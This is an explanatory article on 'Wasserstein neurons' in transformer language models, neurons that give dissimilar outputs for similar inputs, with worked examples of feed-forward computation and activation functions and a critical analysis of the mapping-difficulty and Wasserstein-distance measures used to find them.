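# Neurons that send similar inputs to dissimilar outputs in transformer language models

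## What is a neuron in a language model, and what does it take to interpret one?

A neuron in a language model takes in a long list of numbers that represents a piece of text and outputs a single number. Most neurons give similar outputs for similar inputs, but a few give very different outputs for two lists that are nearly the same. Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024) described these neurons in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity* and named them Wasserstein neurons, after the statistical distance they used to find them. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) later linked them to grammar in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*. Both papers, and nearly all the direct evidence on the subject, come from the same group at MIT and its collaborators. Explaining what a neuron does in words, for example by saying that it responds to colour terms, assumes that inputs of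 the same kind will get about the same output, and this assumption can fail for Wasserstein neurons.

### From a token to an input vector

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In Pythia 1.4B, a model that appears in both papers, the vector has 2,048 entries. Pythia is a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released the models for research, with 154 saved copies of each from different points in its training.

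At the start, every occurrence of the word "bank" has the same vector. The vector then passes through the model's layers, of which Pythia 1.4B has 24. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so a given layer receives the starting vector plus everything that the earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the shared channel through which the parts of a transformer exchange information. After a few layers, "bank" in a sentence about loans and "bank" in a sentence about a river can have quite different vectors.

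In the standard design the attention module goes first, and the feed-forward block works on the result. Pythia runs the two side by side from the same incoming vector:

h_new = h_old + Attention(h_old) + FeedForward(h_old)

Pythia 1.4B runs its attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel, and this affects which inputs count as similar. Kong and colleagues took their single-neuron examples from the model's second feed-forward block, whose input vectors have therefore been mixed with information from other words only once.

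Before the feed-forward block, a normalisation step rescales the vector. In LayerNorm, as described in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the model subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Vectors of very different lengths end up with roughly comparable lengths, so they differ mostly in direction. The normalised vector is the neuron's input vector, written x below. It represents a token in its context at one particular layer.

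### What a feed-forward block computes

In models built like GPT-2, Pythia among them, the feed-forward block turns x into an output vector y as follows (leaving out the constant bias terms that some models add):

y = W_down GELU(W_up x)

W_up and W_down are matrices (tables of weights learned in training), and GELU is a simple curve described in the next part. The model evaluates the formula from right to left. W_up has several thousand rows, each with one weight for every entry of x. The model multiplies each weight in a row by the matching entry of x and adds up the products to get their dot product. For example, if x had three entries instead of 2,048, an input of (1, 0.5, −2) and a row of (0.4, 0.2, 0.75) would give 0.4 + 0.1 − 1.5 = −1. The row is the neuron, and −1 is its pre-activation on that input.

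Next the model applies GELU to each pre-activation separately. W_down then turns the thousands of results back into a vector of the original length, which the block adds to the residual stream. Each neuron has its own column in W_down, and its GELU output sets how much of that column is added.

Llama and most other recent open models use a different block, which Noam Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) under the name SwiGLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that have it. It uses three matrices:

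y = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) * W_up x)

Here the model multiplies the same input vector by two matrices, W_gate and W_up. It applies a function called SiLU to the W_gate results only, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry, which is what the asterisk means. If an entry on the gate side is zero after SiLU, the product is zero, however large the matching W_up entry is.

The matrix just before the nonlinear curve is called the up projection in Pythia but the gate projection in Llama, which can cause confusion. Kong and colleagues studied the neurons in that position, which are rows of W_up in Pythia and rows of W_gate in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. Sawmya and colleagues counted the rows of every matrix in the feed-forward block as neurons, including those of W_down.

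Researchers also differ on which number belongs to a neuron. Stolfo and colleagues, like many others in the field, use "neuron" to mean the value after the activation function. Sawmya, Kong and their co-authors use it to mean the weight row, whose output is the dot product before the activation function. The choice matters little when the dot product is large and positive, but it matters a good deal when the dot product is negative.

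### What happens to negative values

The activation function is a nonlinear function applied between the matrices. Without it, the GPT-2-style block would reduce to a single matrix multiplication. Each of the three activation functions relevant here multiplies the pre-activation z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) writes out this form for each function.

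ReLU, the oldest of the three, multiplies z by 1 when z is positive and by 0 when z is negative, so every negative pre-activation becomes exactly zero.

*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced GELU, which multiplies the pre-activation z by the probability that a random draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z. This factor rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as z increases, so a slightly negative pre-activation still produces a nonzero output.

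SiLU uses the factor 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which has much the same shape but a longer tail. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) proposed SiLU for programs that learned to play Tetris and Atari games.

Working the formulas out for a few values gives:

| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
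| −4 | 0 | −0.0001 | −0.07 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 3.93 |

Suppose a neuron has a pre-activation of −1 on one input and −4 on another. ReLU outputs zero for both. GELU and SiLU keep part of the difference, because both curves dip below zero and then rise back towards it as the pre-activation becomes more negative. SiLU reaches its lowest point, about −0.28, near z = −1.28, as Elfwing and colleagues note. The pre-activation of −1 therefore gives a clearly negative output, while −4 gives an output close to zero.

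A Llama-style block then multiplies the gate's small negative output by a value from the up projection. A gate pre-activation of −1 and an up value of 3 give about −0.8, where ReLU would give zero. If the up value is −3, the product is about +0.8.

These negative outputs are small compared with the positive ones, which have no upper limit, so one might reasonably guess that models don't use them. Kong and colleagues point out that much work on single neurons has implicitly assumed this. Researchers commonly interpret a neuron by the inputs that give it the highest pre-activations, a habit left over from ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative pre-activation. Only experiments on a GELU or SiLU model can show whether it uses the negative range.

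### What it takes to interpret one

A neuron's row of weights determines its output exactly for any input vector, but people can't understand the neuron by reading 2,048 weights or the numbers in the input vector. Interpreting a neuron means replacing the weights with a short description of how its output depends on the text. The description must predict the neuron's output on text that wasn't used to write it.

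Barez and colleagues give the idealised case of a neuron whose activation is large and positive whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Using the description "responds to the word blue", a reader could predict where the neuron's activation will be high in new text. Barez and colleagues also require that manipulating the neuron push the model's output towards or away from things related to blue. A neuron's activation might reliably track a word even if the rest of the model doesn't use it.

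Researchers usually check whether a model uses a component by ablation, which means overwriting the component's output with a fixed value and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. The value may be zero or, as in Stolfo and colleagues' work, the neuron's own average. A common measure of the damage is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each actual next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among ten tokens.

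Any combination of numbers in a language model might carry meaning, but individual neurons are a natural place to look for it because the activation function acts on each neuron's value separately. Nothing similar singles out the individual entries of the residual stream. A neuron may still lack a short description, however orderly its behavior, because the network may track a regularity that people have no word for.

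The better-known obstacle is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names in one context and for date formats, code fragments or proper names in others. A person could describe this neuron by listing its four triggers, but they do not form a single concept, and the first three give no reason to expect the fourth. Sawmya and colleagues treat all neurons as polysemantic, based on a suspicion in earlier work that every neuron is polysemantic to some degree.

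The leading explanation is superposition. A feature, in this literature, is a property of the input that the model represents as a unit, often as a direction in the space of its internal vectors. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has neurons, using directions that are not at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training very small networks on made-up data. In one example, a network represents five features in two dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so the five features have to overlap.

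If the five directions are spread evenly round a circle, 72 degrees apart, their overlap produces false readings. When one feature is present at strength 1, the reading along either neighbouring direction is about 0.31, although neither neighbouring feature is present. Along the two farther directions the reading is about −0.81, which a ReLU sets to zero. The scheme works as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are present at any one time, because most of the possible collisions then never happen. It also explains polysemantic neurons, since with five directions and only two axes, each axis must respond to several features.

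Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues caution that finding polysemantic neurons does not show that superposition produced them. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

If features lie along directions that involve many neurons, it makes sense to search for those directions. One way is to train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions from a much larger dictionary. Many of these directions are easier to match to a single concept than neurons are, and changing the model's internal vectors along some of them alters what the model writes.

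All of this addresses neurons that give the same high output for dissimilar inputs. A Wasserstein neuron poses nearly the reverse problem, since it gives dissimilar outputs for similar inputs, though Sawmya and colleagues regard it as another sign of polysemanticity.

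## What does it mean for a neuron to send similar inputs to dissimilar outputs?

A neuron's pre-activation is a linear function of its input vector, so it can't jump as the input changes. When two nearly identical inputs get very different outputs, it is because of the direction in which they differ.

### How far apart two outputs can be

Take a neuron with weights w and two input vectors, x_i and x_j. Its pre-activations are y_i = w·x_i and y_j = w·x_j. Subtracting one from the other gives

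y_i − y_j = w·(x_i − x_j)

If the neuron has a bias term, the term is the same for both inputs and cancels out. The size of a dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, so

|y_i − y_j| = ||w|| ||x_i − x_j|| |cos θ|

Here ||w|| is the length of the weight vector w, ||x_i − x_j|| is the distance between the inputs, and θ is the angle between w and x_i − x_j. Since |cos θ| is never more than 1, the outputs can differ by at most ||w|| times the input distance. They differ by that much when w is parallel to x_i − x_j, and they are equal when w is perpendicular to it.

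In a space with many dimensions, most pairs of directions are nearly at right angles. For two random directions in the 2,048 dimensions of Pythia 1.4B, |cos θ| is typically around 0.02. A neuron whose weight vector lined up with the difference between two inputs would separate them about 45 times as far as a neuron with a randomly oriented weight vector of the same length. Real weights and inputs aren't random, so this only gives a sense of scale.

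Longer weight vectors also push outputs further apart. Sawmya and colleagues checked whether Wasserstein neurons simply have larger weights, using the up projection of Pythia 1.4B's second feed-forward block. They compared the 3 per cent of neurons with the least Gaussian outputs to the 3 per cent with the largest average weights. Only one neuron was in both groups, whereas chance alone would put about seven of the matrix's 8,192 neurons in both. Average weight size differs slightly from length, because a few very large weights add more to the length than to the average. Still, length seems unlikely to be the explanation, so the remaining candidate is the direction of the weight vectors.

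### A two-dimensional example

Suppose inputs have two entries and a neuron has weights w = (0, 4), so its output is four times the second entry. For comparison, a second neuron has weights v = (4, 0), so its output is four times the first entry. Both weight vectors have length 4. The three example inputs are a = (10, 1), b = (10, 1.5) and c = (4, 1).

| Pair | Input distance | Output difference for w | Output difference for v |
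|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| a and c | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| b and c | 6.02 | 2 | 24 |

The difference between a and b points exactly along w, so the outputs differ by the full 4 × 0.5 = 2. The difference between a and c is at right angles to w, so their outputs are equal even though a and c are twelve times as far apart as a and b. The neuron with weights v gives similar outputs for the close pair and very different outputs for the distant pair, as one would expect.

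A difference of 2 is small next to v's 24, but it is the entire range of w's outputs on these three inputs. If other inputs had second entries anywhere from 0 to 100, w's outputs would run from 0 to 400, and 4 and 6 would be close together. In the example, the inputs vary a lot in one direction and only a little in the direction of w. The property therefore depends on the data as well as the neuron, and the same row of weights might not separate any close pairs on different text.

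Sawmya and colleagues found the same contrast in real inputs. They ran WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, through Pythia 1.4B and plotted the distance between the two inputs in each pair against the distance between their outputs. For a randomly chosen neuron, the outputs got closer together as the inputs did. For a Wasserstein neuron from the same matrix, fairly similar inputs could still produce outputs that differed by almost the neuron's whole output range.

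### Sensitivity to small artificial changes

The gradient of a single neuron's pre-activation with respect to its input vector, meaning the direction and rate of its steepest change, is w at every input. The pre-activation is therefore equally sensitive to small changes around all inputs. This differs from the instability of image classifiers, where a tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture can produce a different label. The gradient of a whole network varies from one input to another, so a network can be stable around some inputs and unstable around others.

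Adding a small artificial change of length ε to an input vector changes the neuron's output by at most ε||w||. In the example, adding (0, 0.5) to any input raises w's output by 2, and adding (0.5, 0) raises v's output by 2. This test gives the same result for both neurons because their weight vectors are equally long. The difference appears only because the data contain two inputs that differ by (0, 0.5). Researchers therefore have to run real text through the model to find Wasserstein neurons.

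The activation function can't turn a small difference in pre-activation into a large difference in output. GELU's slope never exceeds about 1.13 and SiLU's never exceeds about 1.10, so neither can widen the gap between two pre-activations by more than 13 per cent.

The linear formula only covers the step from the input vector to the pre-activation. The earlier layers turn text into input vectors nonlinearly, so changing one word may move a vector a long way or hardly at all. Similar vectors can also come from dissimilar pieces of text.

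### What counts as similar

Sawmya et al. and Kong et al. both measure similarity by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding entries. For the up and gate projections, they apply it to the normalised input vectors.

In Pythia 1.4B, LayerNorm gives every vector a length of about 45 before applying the learned scale and shift. At that stage, the distance between two vectors depends only on the angle between them. Two vectors at right angles are 64 apart, and two with a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) of 0.9 are about 20 apart.

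Both papers then divide each distance by the largest one in the sample. "Similar" therefore means close relative to the most distant pair, so a single unusual token can make all the other pairs look closer. Neither paper gives the distance between two occurrences of the same word in different sentences, which would be a more familiar reference point.

Tokens whose input vectors are close together don't always have similar meanings. Kong and colleagues found, for instance, that the vectors of "for" and "the" could be close, although few people would call the words similar in meaning. An input vector carries many kinds of information about a token, including its grammatical form, and Euclidean distance combines them all into one number.

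Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained simple classifiers to predict two of these kinds of information, a word's base form and its inflection (such as plural or past tense), from the vectors in each layer of 25 models. In English, a linear classifier predicted inflection with roughly 90 to 100 per cent accuracy throughout the layers. For base forms, accuracy started at 80 to 100 per cent and fell in later layers. "Walked" shares its base form with "walk" and its tense with "jumped", so whether it is more similar to "walk" or to "jumped" depends on which kind of information one cares about.

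A linear classifier scores its inputs with dot products, just as a neuron does. If a classifier can detect tense in a vector, a neuron could in principle have weights in the same direction as the classifier's. It could then separate "walk" from "walked" even if the two vectors were otherwise nearly the same.

### When a few dimensions dominate the distance

Euclidean distance also depends on how much each entry varies. If a few entries vary far more than the rest, they largely determine which vectors are close. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that this happens in several language models and called these entries "rogue dimensions".

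They took vectors for 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and measured the distances between 500,000 random pairs. They then removed the few of the 768 dimensions with the highest variance and measured the distances again. The table gives the share of the variation in the original distances that the new distances explain when three dimensions are removed. A value near 1 means removing them made almost no difference.

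| Layer | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 0.783 | 0.992 |
| 3 | 0.257 | 0.993 |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.987 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.924 |
| 11 | 0.974 | 0.433 |
| 12 | 0.333 | 0.989 |

In layer 9 of GPT-2, three of the 768 dimensions accounted for almost all of the distances. The effect is nearly absent from the first layer of both models, but it doesn't grow steadily with depth, since GPT-2's figure is back at 0.974 in layer 11.

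These dimensions often had special values for full stops or for the first token of the input. In a related test on cosine similarity, Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant dimensions of GPT-2's final layer to zero, and the model's predictions barely changed. They also standardised the vectors by subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine similarities then matched human ratings of word similarity better in nearly all layers, but not in the early layers of BERT.

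Standardising removes the puzzle from the two-dimensional example. Across a, b and c, the first entry has a standard deviation of about 2.83 and the second about 0.24. Dividing by these puts a at a distance of 2.12 from both b and c. If the weights are rescaled to match, w gives exactly the same outputs as before, but the pair it separates is no longer especially close.

Transformers already do a similar rescaling with LayerNorm's learned scale, which *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) calls the gain. An engineer could remove the gain from LayerNorm and instead multiply the matching weights of every neuron in the next matrix by it. The model would compute the same outputs, but the distances between input vectors would change. Whether a neuron separates "similar" inputs therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of where to store the gain.

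### How much this matters for feed-forward neurons

Timkey and van Schijndel studied older models and measured the vectors that pass between layers, not the normalised vectors that enter a feed-forward block. Li and Subramani, who also measured vectors before normalisation, found a related pattern in some newer models. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a handful of directions accounted for over 90 per cent of the variance, and some vector entries were unusually large. The largest entries reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. In the Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2 models, the variance did not suddenly collapse into a few directions.

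Normalisation probably weakens the effect. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that normalisation immediately scales down very large activations. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) found that the learned normalisation scale in BERT and GPT-2 tends to shrink the outlying dimensions of a feed-forward block's output, though this was in the normalisation step after the block.

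Normalisation can make unrelated tokens look alike. A few tokens have massive activations, which are vector entries far larger than the rest. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), which mainly studies Llama and Qwen models, shows that normalisation turns these tokens into nearly identical vectors with few sizeable entries.

Suppose one of 2,048 entries is 1,000 and the others are around 1 in size. Normalisation divides them all by about 22, leaving the large entry at about 45 and the others at about 0.05. Two unrelated tokens with the same large entry would then be about 3 apart, compared with about 64 for two ordinary unrelated tokens. Massive activations like this only appear in intermediate layers, so they matter less for neurons near the start of a model.

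Unusual dimensions aren't always noise, either. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found that 36 of the 5,120 dimensions in the last layer of Pythia 12B had extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent. Such dimensions don't necessarily dominate distances, because an entry that is large but constant cancels out when one vector is subtracted from another. But where they vary, standardising would reduce the influence of information that the model uses.

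The problem is probably small for the best-studied Wasserstein neurons. They are in the second feed-forward block of Pythia 1.4B, whose input is the normalised output of the first layer, and Timkey and van Schijndel found almost no distortion in the first layer of GPT-2 and BERT. The problem could be larger for neurons in the middle of the model. Neither Sawmya and colleagues nor Kong and colleagues report repeating their measurements with standardised inputs, which would show how many close pairs stay close when every dimension counts equally.

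## How is the property measured, and do the measures capture it?

Sawmya and colleagues proposed two measures. Mapping difficulty (MD) compares the distance between two outputs with the distance between their inputs, averaged over many pairs. Wasserstein distance (WD) uses only the outputs and measures how far their distribution is from a Gaussian, or bell curve. The two measures pick out mostly the same neurons, though some of that agreement follows from the formula for MD. Most experiments on the subject select neurons by WD. However, a neuron can score high on both measures without separating inputs that are close together.

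### Collecting inputs and outputs

To score the neurons in a matrix, researchers run WikiText-2 through the model and save each token's input vector and every neuron's output for it. For the second up projection of Pythia 1.4B, 10,000 tokens would give 10,000 input vectors, and each of the 8,192 neurons would have 10,000 outputs. All the neurons receive the same inputs, so any difference between their scores comes from their weights.

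MD also requires pairs of tokens. Sawmya and colleagues define it over all possible pairs, but 10,000 tokens make about 50 million pairs. Kong and colleagues instead drew pairs at random from the WikiText-2 test set. To examine single neurons more closely, they sampled 2,000 tokens from the validation set and formed 1,000 pairs.

### Mapping difficulty

The formula for MD is

MD = mean over pairs of (|y_i − y_j| / N_y) / (||x_i − x_j|| / N_x)

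Here N_x is the largest distance between two inputs in the sample, and N_y is the median distance between two outputs. Dividing by N_x puts all the input distances between 0 and 1. Dividing by N_y gives a typical pair an output distance of about 1. Each pair's ratio is its scaled output distance divided by its scaled input distance, and MD is the average of these ratios.

Sawmya and colleagues divided the input distances by their maximum only to get a scale from 0 to 1. They considered doing the same for the output distances, but a very small number of pairs had output distances far larger than all the others, so the maximum was not representative of the rest. They also considered the mean, but a Wasserstein neuron has many pairs with unusually large output distances, which raise its mean, so dividing by the mean would partly hide the pairs they wanted to detect. The median is much less sensitive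 to such pairs.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows how the calculation works. For the inputs a = (10, 1), b = (10, 1.5) and c = (4, 1), the neuron w outputs 4, 6 and 4, and the neuron v outputs 40, 40 and 16.

| Pair | Scaled input distance | Scaled output distance for w | Ratio for w | Scaled output distance for v | Ratio for v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.083 | 1 | 12.04 | 0 | 0 |
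| a and c | 0.997 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| b and c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Mean (MD)** | | | **4.35** | | **0.67** |

Neuron w has the higher MD because it separates a and b, the only close pair. MD does not depend on the length of the weight vector, since doubling the weights doubles every output distance and therefore the median.

Sawmya and colleagues describe MD as measuring how often a neuron must produce dissimilar outputs from similar inputs. However, MD is an average, not a count, and a pair can have a high ratio even if its inputs are not similar. Two inputs a fifth of the maximum distance apart have a ratio of 5 if their outputs differ by the median amount. Two inputs at the maximum distance also have a ratio of 5 if their outputs differ by five times the median.

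The same ambiguity affects the choice of example pairs. Kong and colleagues look for the pairs with the highest ratios to find out what a neuron separates. For any one neuron, the ratio is a constant multiple of |cos θ|, so the highest-ranked pairs are those whose difference lines up best with the weights, whether or not the two inputs are close. However, for their main example, neuron 5176 in Pythia 1.4B, the two inputs were fairly close in each of the ten highest-ranked pairs.

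### Wasserstein distance

To compute WD, Sawmya and colleagues first standardise a neuron's outputs by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The range of outputs varies a lot from neuron to neuron, and they wanted to compare only the shapes of the distributions. They then calculate

WD = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(z) − Φ⁻¹(z)| dz

F⁻¹(z) is the value that a share z of the neuron's standardised outputs fall below, and Φ⁻¹(z) is the corresponding value for a standard Gaussian. For example, 90 per cent of a standard Gaussian lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. If 90 per cent of a neuron's outputs lie below 0.5, the difference at z = 0.9 is 0.78. WD is the average of these differences over all values of z. It is also the smallest average distance the outputs would have to move to match the standard Gaussian.

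With real data, this means sorting the outputs and comparing each with the corresponding value from a Gaussian. For example, suppose a neuron has only four outputs, 0, 0, 0 and 4. Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is 1.73, so the standardised values are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. Four points of a Gaussian, evenly spaced in probability, would be at about −1.15, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.15. The differences are 0.57, 0.26, 0.90 and 0.58, and their average, about 0.58, is the WD.

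Sawmya and colleagues report the WD of two neurons in Llama-2-7B. A randomly chosen neuron had a WD of 0.050, meaning its outputs would have to move by an average of 0.050 standard deviations to become Gaussian. An entangled neuron had a WD of 0.524. For comparison, a uniform distribution has a WD of about 0.15, and a distribution split evenly between two tight clusters has a WD of about 0.54.

They considered other measures of shape, including entropy, and found WD the most effective at identifying neurons with strikingly irregular outputs. Researchers define Wasserstein neurons as those with the highest WD in a layer, not as those above a fixed value, and the share they take varies. Kong and colleagues mostly use the top 1 per cent, while Sawmya and colleagues use the top 3 per cent in their pruning experiments and the top 10 per cent in one of their clustering experiments. Every layer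 therefore has Wasserstein neurons by definition, and how unusual they are depends on the layer.

The formula for WD doesn't include the inputs, so WD can only be an indirect sign that a neuron separates similar ones. For example, neuron w outputs 4, 6 and 4, while neuron v outputs 40, 40 and 16. One of w's values is above the other two and one of v's is below, so once standardised, the two sets of outputs are mirror images and have the same WD. But w gives the closest pair of inputs different outputs, 4 and 6, while v outputs 40 for both.

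### How well the two measures agree

Even if WD can't distinguish w from v in principle, it could still work well for the neurons in real language models. Sawmya and colleagues plotted MD against WD for the neurons in the second up projection of Pythia 1.4B and described the two as highly correlated, but gave no correlation coefficient in the text.

Kong and colleagues tested the agreement more thoroughly in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of its 32 gate projections, they calculated the Jaccard index between the top 1 per cent of neurons by WD and the top 1 per cent by MD. The index is the number of neurons in both groups divided by the number in at least one, so it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical groups.

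Kong and colleagues did the same with two simpler measures of shape, skewness and excess kurtosis, ignoring the sign of both. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. Excess kurtosis is high when a distribution has a few values very far from the rest. Each gate projection has 14,336 neurons, so the top 1 per cent is 143 neurons, and one can work out from the index how many neurons two groups share.

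| Measures compared | Jaccard index, lowest to highest layer | Neurons shared, out of 143 |
|---|---|---|
| WD and MD | 0.67 to 0.83 | 115 to 130 |
| WD and skewness | 0.24 to 0.53 | 56 to 99 |
| WD and kurtosis | 0.08 to 0.28 | 22 to 63 |
| MD and skewness | 0.20 to 0.56 | 47 to 103 |
| MD and kurtosis | 0.05 to 0.29 | 14 to 65 |

In an average layer, selecting 143 neurons by WD finds about 123 of the 143 with the highest MD. Two groups of that size chosen at random would share one or two neurons. In every layer, WD and MD agreed with each other more than either agreed with skewness or kurtosis.

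The comparison with kurtosis matters because a few extreme tokens can produce a high WD. Suppose a neuron's outputs are Gaussian except that one in 1,000 is 30 standard deviations away. Those rare values inflate the overall standard deviation, so standardising moves the other outputs closer to the mean. The neuron's WD is then about 0.24, nearly five times that of the random neuron in Llama-2-7B. Its kurtosis would also be very high. The low overlap between WD and kurtosis therefore suggests that most Wasserstein neurons have high WD because of something more widespread than a few extreme tokens.

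Kong and colleagues also repeated their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with neurons selected by MD, and the results were qualitatively the same. Their findings about what these neurons do therefore don't depend on which of the two measures is used, although a weakness shared by both measures could still affect the findings.

### How the shape of the outputs affects mapping difficulty

The following calculations come from neither paper. They show that MD depends heavily on the shape of the output distribution, which is what WD measures.

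Imagine that all pairs of inputs are equally far apart. Every scaled input distance is then 1, and MD reduces to

MD = mean output distance / median output distance

This "gap ratio" depends only on the shape of the output distribution, not on which input gets which output. MD would then not measure anything about similar inputs, because no two inputs would be more similar than any others.

Real input distances vary, but a neuron's MD still can't be lower than its gap ratio. Scaled input distances never exceed 1, so dividing by them can't lower a pair's ratio. The table gives the gap ratio and WD for several distributions. In the two rows with unequal clusters, each cluster is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1.

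| Distribution of outputs | Gap ratio | WD |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.18 | 0 |
| Flat between two limits | 1.14 | 0.15 |
| Three equal, tight, evenly spaced clusters | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| 99 per cent near 0 and 1 per cent near 3 | 1.74 | 0.59 |
| 90 per cent near 0 and 10 per cent near 3 | 5.2 | 0.68 |

The Gaussian figure holds for any mean and standard deviation. The difference between two random draws from a Gaussian is itself Gaussian. Its average size is 0.80 of its standard deviation, and its median size is 0.67 of it. The ratio of the unrounded values is about 1.18.

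For the neuron with 10 per cent of its outputs near 3, a random pair of outputs has an 82 per cent chance of falling in the same cluster, so the median output distance is a within-cluster distance, about 0.12. The other 18 per cent of pairs are about 3 apart, which raises the mean to 0.63, roughly 5.2 times the median. WD is also high, at 0.68. Both MD and WD would therefore be high for this neuron even if its outputs were unrelated to how similar the inputs were.

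If the three-cluster neuron's clusters are at −1, 0 and 1, two random outputs fall in the same cluster a third of the time, in neighbouring clusters four ninths of the time, and in opposite outer clusters two ninths of the time. The median distance between two outputs is then 1 and the mean is 0.89. The neuron's WD of 0.37 is more than seven times that of the random neuron in Llama-2-7B, but its gap ratio is lower than a Gaussian neuron's. A neuron that sorted tokens cleanly into three equally common categories could therefore be far from Gaussian and still have a low MD.

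The gap ratio is large when more than half of the output pairs fall within a cluster, because the median output distance is then small. This always happens when one cluster holds at least 71 per cent of the outputs, since 0.71 squared is just over a half. When fewer than half of the pairs share a cluster, the median is itself a distance between clusters, and the gap ratio stays low. The Pythia 1.4B Wasserstein neurons that Kong and colleagues plot have a dominant peak near zero and smaller lumps among the negative values, so they look more like the 90/10 case than the three-cluster case.

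MD also depends on how tight the clusters are, which hardly affects WD. If the two clusters in the 90/10 case had a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the gap ratio would rise from 5.2 to about 45, but WD only from 0.68 to 0.75. MD could also easily undervalue a neuron that separates a rare kind of token. The neuron with 1 per cent of its outputs near 3 has a higher WD than the entangled neuron in Llama-2-7B, but a gap ratio of just 1.74. MD would also be noisy for such a neuron, because only about 20 of 1,000 random pairs would contain one token from each cluster.

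How much the gap ratio matters in practice depends on how much the input distances vary. Suppose no pair of inputs in a layer is closer than half the maximum distance. Each scaled input distance is then between a half and 1, so MD is at most twice the gap ratio. A Gaussian neuron in that layer could have an MD of at most 2.4, while the 90/10 neuron would have one of at least 5.2, so no arrangement of the inputs could give the Gaussian neuron the higher MD.

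In Pythia 1.4B, before LayerNorm's learned scale is applied, two vectors are less than half as far apart as two vectors at right angles only if their cosine similarity is above 0.75. Neither paper reports what share of pairs are this close. If few are, most of the correlation between MD and WD could come from the shape of the outputs, but if many are, MD may better reflect the property it was meant to measure.

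One of Sawmya and colleagues' results is compatible with MD and WD measuring different things in real models, but it would be hard to draw that conclusion from this result alone. They grouped similar inputs together, gave each group its own pruned copy of the weights, and recalculated both measures within the groups. For Pythia 1.4B neurons with a high WD, the median fall was 42 per cent for WD and 9 per cent for MD. These percentages aren't comparable, because a perfectly Gaussian neuron has a WD of 0 but an MD of at least 1.18, so WD can fall by 100 per cent and MD can't. Recalculating within groups also changes N_x and N_y.

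### A high score without any close pairs

A high MD doesn't even guarantee that a neuron separates inputs that are relatively close. Suppose 90 per cent of the inputs form one group and 10 per cent another, with inputs in different groups twice as far apart as inputs in the same group. A neuron gives outputs near 0 for the large group and near 3 for the small one, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. As one would expect of an ordinary neuron, it gives similar outputs for similar inputs and different outputs for different ones.

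The neuron's MD is nevertheless about 6.0. Pairs within a group contribute about 1.5 to this average, even though their scaled input distance is only 0.5. Pairs from different groups contribute the other 4.4, because their outputs are about 25 medians apart. Its WD is 0.68, so it would count as highly entangled on both measures.

A neuron like this could exist in a language model if some kind of token, such as punctuation, had input vectors far from all the others. That doesn't mean most Wasserstein neurons are like this. Both papers' plots of individual neurons show pairs of similar inputs with dissimilar outputs, without relying on an average. But the plots cover only a few neurons, and researchers have used WD and MD to classify thousands.

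### Shuffling the outputs

Randomly reassigning a neuron's outputs to its inputs and recalculating MD would show how much of its MD comes from the distribution of its outputs. WD, N_x and N_y would stay exactly the same, because only the pairing of inputs with outputs changes. Neither paper reports this check.

On average over many shuffles, the result has a simple form:

shuffled MD = gap ratio × mean of (N_x / input distance)

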